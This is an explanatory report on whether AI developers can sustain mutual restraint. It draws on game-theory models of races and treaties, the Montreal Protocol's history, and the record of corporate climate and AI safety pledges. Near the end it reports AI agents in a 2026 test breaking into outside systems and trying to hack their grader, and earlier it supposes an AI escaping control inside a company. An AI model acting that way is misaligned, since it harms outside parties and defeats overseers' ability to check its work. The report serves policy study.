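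One company's caution would probably have a limited effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three developers almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut their own from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction possible if all three slowed together. According to the University of Chicago article, a government-sponsored project that put safety first could also encourage private competitors to be more careful.

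Safety methods that put a team at less of a disadvantage in the race could help even if nobody slowed down out of goodwill. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the disadvantage from being careful has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, full enmity and no information about capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

Developers might lose some of this improvement by going faster, though. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if developers had kept the same pace. But they put more of their compute into capability research, so it fell only to 66%.

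## Does having fewer actors make restraint easier to sustain?

Most of the race models above become less dangerous with fewer teams, but even two teams race. They might do better by agreeing to hold back. No authority can enforce such an agreement between governments or between rival developers in different countries, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to join and keep it. Economists who study pollution treaties have worked out how the number of parties affects such agreements.

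### How many members can an agreement hold?

The best-known result comes from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). Suppose each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs the country q²/2, so the next unit costs it about q. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gained. Members of an agreement also count the benefits to one another, so each of n members cuts n units.

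With N countries in all, the members cut n² units between them and the outsiders cut N − n. A country's payoff is the total cut minus its own cost:

- If it joins as the nth member: n² + (N − n) − n²/2
- If it stays out, leaving n − 1 members: (n − 1)² + (N − n + 1) − 1/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (n − 1)(3 − n)/2, which is positive when n is 2, zero when n is 3 and negative when n is larger. If an indifferent country joins, the agreement ends up with three members. N cancels out, so this holds whether there are five countries or 200.

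The table shows the payoffs with five countries.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

A country that leaves the three-member agreement gets 6.5, the same as it got as a member. A fourth country would get 9 by joining but gets 10.5 by staying out. All five countries would be better off in a five-member agreement than in a three-member one, but each would leave it, because a country outside a four-member agreement gets 16.5.

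Without an agreement, the five countries' payoffs total 22.5. An agreement among three of them raises the total to 40.5, and full cooperation would raise it to 62.5, so the three-member agreement achieves 18 of the possible gain of 40, or 45%. With 100 countries, a three-member agreement achieves 588 of a possible 490,050, or about 0.12%. With nine, the number of leading AI developers counted earlier, the share is 15%. In this model, having fewer actors therefore doesn't make the agreement larger, but it does mean that three members achieve a much larger share of the possible gain.

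The figure of three members depends on how the cost of cutting emissions rises. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, showed that if the cost of cutting each additional unit rises ever more steeply, no agreement with more than two members is stable. If that cost levels off, an agreement of any size can be stable. Suppose the cost of each additional unit rises as before up to 4 units, then only a ninth as fast. Five members would cut 13 units each, but if one left, the other four would cut only 4 each. The country that left would get a net benefit of 16.5, the same as it had as a member, so it would gain nothing by leaving. The three-member agreement also remains possible, and countries could fail to move beyond it.

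Countries also cut emissions more without an agreement when there are fewer of them, because each bears a larger share of the damage it causes. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated that ten equal countries acting alone would each set a carbon price at 10% of the level best for the world. For countries of different sizes, the figure is the sum of their squared shares of world output, which is about 12% for the actual distribution. This assumes that damage is proportional to output.

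That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI companies. Five equal countries each bear a fifth of the damage, but five developers might each bear 1% and leave the other 95% to the public. In the units of Barrett's model, each developer would then make 1 unit of effort if acting alone and 5 units under a perfect agreement among all five, while the best outcome for the world would require 100 from each. A small group may serve its members' common interest well, but the developers' common interest covers only 5% of the harm.

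### Threats and patience

In Barrett's three-member result, countries decide once. Developers deal with each other for years, so they can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats.

Suppose n players each decide in every period whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates gives up c and produces a benefit B, which is split equally among all n players. If everyone cooperates, each player gets B − c per period. A player who cheats keeps c but loses its B/n share of the benefit it would have produced, so it gains c − B/n in that period. If the others then stop cooperating for good, it loses B − c in every later period.

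How much those later losses count depends on the weight w that players put on the next period compared with this one. The weight is below 1 because people prefer money sooner, and because the game might end. The later losses are worth (B − c) × w/(1 − w) today. The threat works if this is at least c − B/n, which rearranges to:

w ≥ (nc − B)/((n − 1)B)

With B = 2 and c = 1, five players must give future payoffs a weight of at least 0.375 to sustain cooperation, and 100 players must give them a weight of at least 0.495. Having twenty times as many players makes cooperation only slightly harder because a lone cheat gains 0.6 in a group of five and still less than 1 in a group of 100.

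Slow detection does much more harm. If the others take four periods to notice, the cheat collects its gain four times before it loses anything. The weight must then satisfy w⁴ ≥ 0.375, so w must be at least about 0.78.

| Players | Weight needed if others notice after one period | Weight needed if others notice after four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.84 |

A developer that sees a 40% chance each quarter that someone will win the race and end the game can give next quarter's payoffs at most 60% of the weight it gives this quarter's. It would cooperate in a group of 100 that detected cheating within a quarter, but it would cheat in a group of five that took a year to detect it. Emissions are fairly easy to estimate from fuel use, whereas a developer can train a model for months before outsiders know about it. The difficulty of detecting cheating in AI could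 easily outweigh the advantage of having fewer actors.

Small groups have a clear advantage when members make mistakes. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per period of accidentally breaking the rules, or appearing to, and that a single such incident ends cooperation. The chance that cooperation ends in a given period is then 5% for a group of five and 63% for a group of 100. A milder punishment would help, but the other members would have to be willing to carry it out.

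Barrett (1998) argued in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that a threat to end cooperation for good if someone cheats isn't believable. Everyone would do better to forgive the cheat and start again, and since diplomats can meet and renegotiate, they probably would. Barrett looked for a punishment that the punishers would prefer to carry out, and the best he found was to make the cheat cooperate for a period while nobody else does.

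With five players, B = 2 and c = 1, each punisher gets 0.4 from the cheat's effort during that period. If they all forgave the cheat immediately, each would get 1, so they would forgive. For the punishment to be believable, the number of players can't exceed B/(B − c). With c still at 1, the limit is two players at B = 2, six at B = 1.2 and 101 at B = 1.01.

Barrett presented this as a formal proof of Olson's conjecture that only small groups can fully cooperate without outside enforcement. How small the group must be depends on how much each member has to gain from cooperation. Three countries can be too many when the gains are large, while 200 can be few enough when they are small. This makes restraint in AI harder to sustain, because if restraint would prevent a catastrophe, developers would lose a great deal by carrying out a threat to abandon it when one of them cheats.

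Barrett also separated joining an agreement from complying with it. Cheating can harm the other members no more than leaving would, so a punishment severe enough to stop members from leaving is also severe enough to stop them from cheating. However, his analysis assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. If cheating can be hidden, a developer might sign, benefit from the others' restraint and secretly continue the restricted work.

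### Two firms and a shared hazard

Even two firms, the fewest that can have a collective-action problem, may race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but a disaster would end both firms' profits. They risk that disaster once the leading firm passes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations.

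A numerical example shows where the model's three outcomes come from. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 30%, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. Suppose also that the risk doesn't depend on how far past the threshold the leader goes.

If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by half the difference between 40% and 30%, or 5% a year. The firms race if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, because the extra growth is worth the danger. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 40%, or 20% a year, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. So a firm will slow down whatever its rival does only if the risk is above 20% a year.

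| Annual risk of disaster beyond the threshold | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, and a credible promise to pace could keep both from racing. Below 5%, a promise would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it even if the other then raced forever.

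Faster safety research lowers both limits. If the threshold rose three-quarters as fast as a racing firm advances, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 10%, because a firm would gain less by getting ahead of the threshold. Better safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but in the model that effect is smaller.

Pacing also requires a firm that is ahead to slow down or stop while the follower races to catch up. The leader accepts this only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

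Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new model. A firm that cheats can now build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. In the same example, with firms discounting future profits at 15% a year, the paper's formula puts the longest delay that pacing can survive at about eight months if the annual risk is 6%, and at more than three years if it is 10%. Transparency therefore matters most when the firms are only just willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to let an outside evaluator track their internal work.

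The version with hidden progress assumes that a model creates risk only once the firm deploys it. If an AI system escaped control inside the company, that assumption would be false, and secret racing would be dangerous as well as tempting.

The model also leaves out much of what makes pacing difficult in practice. It has only two firms, and no third can enter. Safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither can move staff from capabilities to safety. Both know exactly where the threshold is, although in reality developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Neither firm can win a permanent prize. However, the model also leaves out concern about harm to the public, which Fudenberg and Koh note would make the firms pace more readily.

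### When one defection is enough

In a small group, each defection does more damage to each of the other members. With B = 2, when one member of a group of 100 defects, each of the others loses 0.02 per period, which they may hardly notice. In a group of five, the loss is 0.4 each, out of a net gain of 1. Restraint on the pace of frontier AI is even more fragile, because the fastest developer sets the pace and a single defector can undo the restraint of all the others.

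An actor may also stay in an agreement because its departure would wreck it. Suppose five developers would each get 10 if they all paced development and 4 if they raced. Any developer that defected would start the race and get 4 plus the value of its head start, so all five stay if the head start is worth less than 6. The fifth country in Karp and Simon's example stays for a similar reason, since its departure would make the others sharply reduce their abatement.

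The size of the gain from defecting is therefore the more serious problem, and a winner-take-all prize would greatly increase it. Suppose that in the repeated game with five players, cheating for one period also won a prize worth 10. The players would then need to put a weight of 0.91 on the next period. That is higher than the weight needed in a game with 100 players and no prize, where the others take four periods to catch a cheat.

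Staying out of an agreement from the start can be better than joining and cheating. In the five-country table, outsiders get 10.5 while the three members get 6.5. Barrett points out that this makes joining a game of chicken. Each country wants an agreement to exist but would rather others made the sacrifices. A developer known for rejecting all limits might therefore get the better position, if enough of the others accepted limits without it.

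The number of developers may not stay small. An agreement among the five leading American developers would leave out at least four Chinese ones, which could catch up within a year if the leaders stopped. A short pause might require only those five to agree, but a longer one would require at least nine, in two countries. The group would also have to give any later entrant a reason to join.

### Making outsiders want to join

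A country can't keep others from enjoying a stable climate the way a golf club can keep people who don't pay dues off its course. Nordhaus therefore proposed a climate club that would penalize non-members through trade, from which countries can be excluded. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members.

He worked through the choice facing the United States if all other high-income countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

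| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would save money by letting the others cut emissions. With a tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion because it could then put tariffs on the remaining outsiders. That income would shrink as more countries joined, and nobody would pay the tariff once every country was a member.

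Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, none joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, cutting emissions cost so much that most countries preferred to pay the tariff unless it was very high. With few members, the tariff also covered less trade, which made staying out even easier.

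Tariffs avoid the problem Barrett found with punishments. Countries that punish others by ending cooperation hurt themselves, but in Nordhaus's model a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to waive it. This result depends on his assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. He wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation, but a large country that rejected the club could ignore such a rule. If that country imposed its own tariffs, punishing it might no longer benefit the club's members.

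The European Union has adopted a narrower measure, a carbon border charge on imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, formally called the carbon border adjustment mechanism. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives the charge's aims as preventing leakage and promoting lower emissions worldwide. Leakage is the part of a restriction's effect that others undo by producing or using more, for instance when steel production moves abroad to escape a carbon price.

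Importers became liable for the charge on 1 January 2026, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with an interest in carbon markets. Anyone who imports at least 50 tonnes of the covered goods in a year has to declare the emissions from making them and hand over certificates to cover those emissions the following September. S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026) reports that importers must start buying certificates in February 2027. At €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, an importer would pay about €151 in charges on a tonne of steel whose production released two tonnes, if the charge applied to all of those emissions.

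The charge also gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes how importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, including under Turkey's emissions trading system. If the exporting country charged €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it would collect €60 on that tonne of steel, and the importer would owe the EU €60 less. The exporter would pay about the same in total, but its own government would keep part of the money.

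Norway and Iceland will join the EU's carbon border charge on 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). Their joining is weak evidence that the charge attracts outsiders, since both already follow much of EU law through the European Economic Area. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products containing a lot of steel or aluminium from 2028, as Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports. The deal still needs formal adoption. It would also allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", which may invite lobbying whenever prices rise.

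Nordhaus doubted that border charges on carbon would persuade many countries to join a climate agreement, because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge would have almost no effect on its coal-fired power stations. A country could also put a carbon price only on the factories that export to Europe. The uniform tariff he proposed would be harder to avoid because it would apply to all exports from a country outside the agreement.

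An AI club could use access to customers in the same way. If member governments barred developers that refused safety limits from selling in their markets, compliant developers would gain customers, so the penalty would benefit some of the members that imposed it. Excluded developers would also lose income they need for chips and staff. But in Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff works on the United States because staying out saves it only $8.2 billion a year. A developer hoping to win a trillion-dollar prize, or a government hoping for a lasting military advantage, would accept much larger losses. Market access also gives little leverage over a developer that releases open-weight models for free, particularly if its own government pays for them.

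## Did a small number of producers make the ozone treaty work?

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, also used trade to penalise countries that did not join, and it regulated an industry about as concentrated as frontier AI. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called the problem a tragedy of the commons.

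According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), fewer than six producers dominated the CFC business. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s, a far larger share than any oil company has of today's carbon emissions. Its European rivals included Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France, and smaller producers operated elsewhere, including in developing countries. World output was more than a million tons a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, 1987), and the United States made about 30% of that.

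### The schedule and the results

The 1987 treaty was a compromise between the American government, which had proposed a 95% cut, and the European Community, which wanted a freeze. Governments tightened it twice in the next five years.

| Agreed | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 | Limited growth for ten years, then halve over the next ten |
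| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 | No change |

American production of Group I CFCs fell from 311,021 tons in 1986 to 676 in 1996, according to the UN Environment Programme's *US Production of Group I CFCs*. These figures are weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

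The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The Antarctic ozone hole still varies greatly with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth- or fifth-smallest since 1992 (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century.

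### A decade of resistance

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont and other producers paid for research and asked regulators to wait for the results. They also said that CFC-related businesses contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. In a 1986 statement, DuPont defended waiting by arguing that any damage would be gradual, so there was time to settle the science first.

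American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most sprays that used CFCs. European governments refused to follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban, as production shifted abroad.

When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobbying group of producers and users. The pressure soon eased because Ronald Reagan's new administration had little interest in further rules and scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss to 2–4%. In Britain, ICI had great influence over the government, which led the opposition to international controls. The same few companies dominated the industry in both 1980 and 1987, so their small number can't by itself explain why governments reached an agreement in 1987 rather than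 earlier.

### Why DuPont changed sides

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. That September, the company publicly backed an international limit.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interest was central to this decision. CFCs were barely profitable by then. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies had the skill to make them, so profit margins would be higher. But nobody would buy them while cheap CFCs remained legal. DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s for lack of a market. Only governments could create that market, and customers had little reason to oppose regulation because CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products. If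 the coolant makes up 1% of the price of a refrigerator, replacing it with one that costs five to ten times as much raises the price by only 4% to 9%.

DuPont also wanted its rivals to face the same rules. It had lost customers to European producers after the American spray ban, and it feared that Congress or the EPA would impose stricter limits at home. It supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European companies would gain no advantage.

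DuPont itself gave a different explanation, later describing its 1988 decision to stop making CFCs altogether as voluntary and based on science. It did announce that decision within a week of a scientific panel's report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. But Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* takes the most cynical view, that the industry's strategy had always been to control the market for replacements. That view is hard to reconcile with DuPont's decision to abandon its research on replacements.

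The expected profits were also far from certain. In March 1988 the company thought substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, and it faced intense foreign competition to develop them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Electronics companies then switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and the company lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

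Concentration helped in one important way, because a handful of large companies could each expect a good share of the new market for CFC substitutes. That gave them a reason to support the rules that would create this market. They would not have had that reason to support a treaty that only reduced their sales.

### What the United States stood to gain

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts less weight on the industry. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the treaty succeeded largely because it was such a good bargain for the United States. At the time, the EPA estimated the treaty's costs and benefits to Americans in billions of 1985 dollars.

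| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States makes the cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Countries join the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States would gain from making the cuts even if no other country made them. It was like the member in Olson's theory who benefits enough to provide a public good alone. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma.

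The EPA's numbers were probably much too high. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits through 2060, less than a third of what the EPA expected for Americans alone. The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165, which explains some of the difference. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits fiftyfold, acting alone would have brought the United States about $27 billion in benefits, still more than the cost. Officials' beliefs about the benefits also mattered more than the true figures, and a study by Reagan's economic advisers helped settle an argument within his administration in favour of strict controls.

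American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage. Without controls, the ozone layer was forecast to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If only the United States made the cuts, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%. With the treaty, they would be 1.9% and 1.2%. The United States could start without other countries, but it needed them to join because their production would eventually have outweighed its cuts.

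### Why the other countries joined

Many of those countries had less to gain. European governments had wanted only a freeze. India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the global population had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs.

The treaty barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, and governments later extended the ban to products such as refrigerators. Suppose a country would save 10 by staying out, but would lose 40 if every other country stopped trading these goods with it. If members account for a fifth of that trade, the country loses 8 and stays out, but if they account for half, it loses 20 and joins. Each new member increases the loss for countries still outside. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the penalty was large from the beginning.

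Sunstein notes that Barrett gives more weight than he does to enforcement and leakage. The trade ban helped with both. A company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member and exporting CFCs back to members, so members had their own reason to enforce the ban. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year, whereas fossil fuels go into almost everything countries trade.

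Rich countries also paid poorer ones to join. In London in 1990, they agreed to set up a fund to cover the cost of switching, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the payments mattered. But the ban on imports from non-members also took effect in 1990, so the two effects are hard to separate. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million, about 2% of what the EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States. In November 2026, members agreed on a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

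The evidence therefore favours a combination of causes. The United States led out of self-interest, and the largest producer stopped resisting because it could hope to sell substitutes. Trade bans and payments best explain why countries with less at stake also joined. The small number of producers made it easier to overcome industry resistance, but would have achieved little without American self-interest, trade bans and payments.

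### Smuggling and secret production

As rich countries stopped making CFCs in the mid-1990s, smugglers began bringing them in from countries that could still make them legally. Owners of old refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed the gas, and in the United States a tax had made legal supplies expensive.

A more serious breach came to light in 2018. Every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010, but atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was making it secretly. In 2019, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The most likely users were foam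 manufacturers, who could save money by buying CFC-11 instead of a legal substitute. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level.

DuPont and ICI had nothing to do with this. CFC-11 is fairly easy to make, so small factories could supply the market once the large companies had left it. An agreement among the original producers would not have stopped these factories.

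The stations that detected the cheating cover only part of the world. They could locate the Chinese emissions because they happened to be downwind, and nobody has traced all of the rest. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer was shrinking. At their November meeting, the treaty's members failed to agree on new stations for monitoring emissions or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

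Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as ingredients in other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would fall. Production has risen instead, and about 3.6% leaks, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Unless governments act, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and tropics by about seven years.

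### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

Frontier AI has only about nine producers, though CFCs had even fewer, with less than half a dozen. AI's supply chain is also narrower, so governments may have more to withhold from countries outside a treaty than they did in 1987.

A profitable safe substitute is much more doubtful for AI. DuPont's new gases cooled a refrigerator about as well as the old ones, so customers gave up little besides money. The AI equivalent would be a way to build equally capable systems without the danger, and no developer has one that removes the risk of losing control of AI. A developer that found such a method first might well lobby, as DuPont did, for rules that made its rivals adopt it. But if the only safe choice is to slow down, the developer has nothing to sell in place of the model it holds back.

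The case for a country to act alone is also weaker for AI than it was for ozone. American officials in 1987 could compare a cost of $21 billion with a benefit many times larger, and they expected the United States to come out ahead even if no other country acted. There is no comparable estimate for AI that governments accept. An American government that slowed its own developers would give up far more than $21 billion if the technology proved as valuable as the developers expect, and it would also worry about China taking the lead.

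Detection may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Scientists can find CFCs by sampling the air, without entering a factory or asking a government's permission. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but not what model it is training or how dangerous that model is. Slow detection also did less harm in the case of ozone. The extra CFC-11 took about six years to discover but did little lasting damage, because ozone loss builds up gradually. An AI developer that secretly broke a limit for six years could get far ahead of those who complied.

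## Do companies' voluntary promises hold in either field?

The Montreal Protocol bound governments, which could fine or shut down companies that kept making CFCs. Companies have also made many voluntary promises about emissions and AI safety. If companies reliably kept such promises, a handful of AI developers could restrain themselves without waiting for a treaty.

### Net-zero pledges

By 2024, more than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had set a target of reaching net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as they emit, or paying others to do so. Most of these targets fall due around 2050, so it is too early to know whether companies will meet them.

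Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. They found that 9% missed their target and another 31% stopped mentioning it. The remaining 60% or so met theirs, which is some evidence that voluntary promises hold, although companies chose their own targets and the pandemic reduced emissions that year.

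The companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. The press rarely reported the failures, and the stock market did not react significantly. Yet the companies had received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets.

Companies also weakened their promises when keeping them became expensive. In 2020 the oil company BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in 2023, after fuel prices rose, and abandoned it in 2025 under pressure from investors who were unhappy with its share price.

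### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A promise that companies make together might be harder to break than one a company makes alone, because the other companies are watching. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set 2030 targets for the most polluting industries. Each bank chose its own targets, and the alliance could not fine a bank that missed them. The alliance grew to more than 140 members.

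Republican politicians in the United States accused the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of organising a boycott of fossil fuels, and in 2022 a group of state attorneys general began investigating the six largest American banks over their membership. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won a second term, and the other five had left by 7 January 2025. In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance closed on 3 October 2025 after a vote of its members.

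The banks that left generally said they would pursue their climate goals on their own, and few mentioned politics. The evidence that political pressure drove them out is mainly the timing of their departures, which is hard to explain otherwise.

The alliance may not have achieved much even before the banks left. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared European banks that had made climate commitments with those that had not. Both groups changed their lending to polluting industries in much the same way, and companies that borrowed from the committed banks were no more likely to set climate targets.

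Competition between banks probably explains part of this. Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from a loan to a coal company. If it refuses and another bank makes the loan, the first bank gives up the $10 million and the coal company burns just as much coal. An AI developer that holds back alone faces a similar problem.

### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect the models' weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. No law required them to comply, and the White House did not set up a body to check whether they did.

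In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over half of the available points, although OpenAI scored 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, but a promise does little to reassure rivals if outsiders can't check it.

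In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Each policy was to say which risks the company itself considered intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The evaluation group METR later counted 12 companies with published policies.

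A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little happens when someone alleges a breach. Google released the model in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and no court or agency was responsible for deciding who was right.

Developers have also made their policies depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. One leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to an article on the legal affairs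 site Lawfare.

Conditional promises make sense in a stag hunt, but if five companies each promise to pause once the other four have verifiably paused, none will go first. The companies wrote their policies separately and had not agreed on a signal for starting a joint pause or a common way to confirm it.

### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Between July and November 2026, employees and then the heads of the leading American developers tried to close this gap.

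| Date | What they asked for or promised | What binds them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees ask the US government to help develop tools for pacing | Nothing, since it is a request | Nobody |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit outside evaluators | Each company's word | The evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies promise four layers of safety controls | A "morally binding" accord | Internal teams, outside auditors and company boards |
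| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model and tries out a 14-day waiting period | Anthropic's word | Anthropic, and in principle its evaluators |

The July attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into outside systems, gave the effort much of its urgency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

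The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes a collective-action problem much as economists would. Each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

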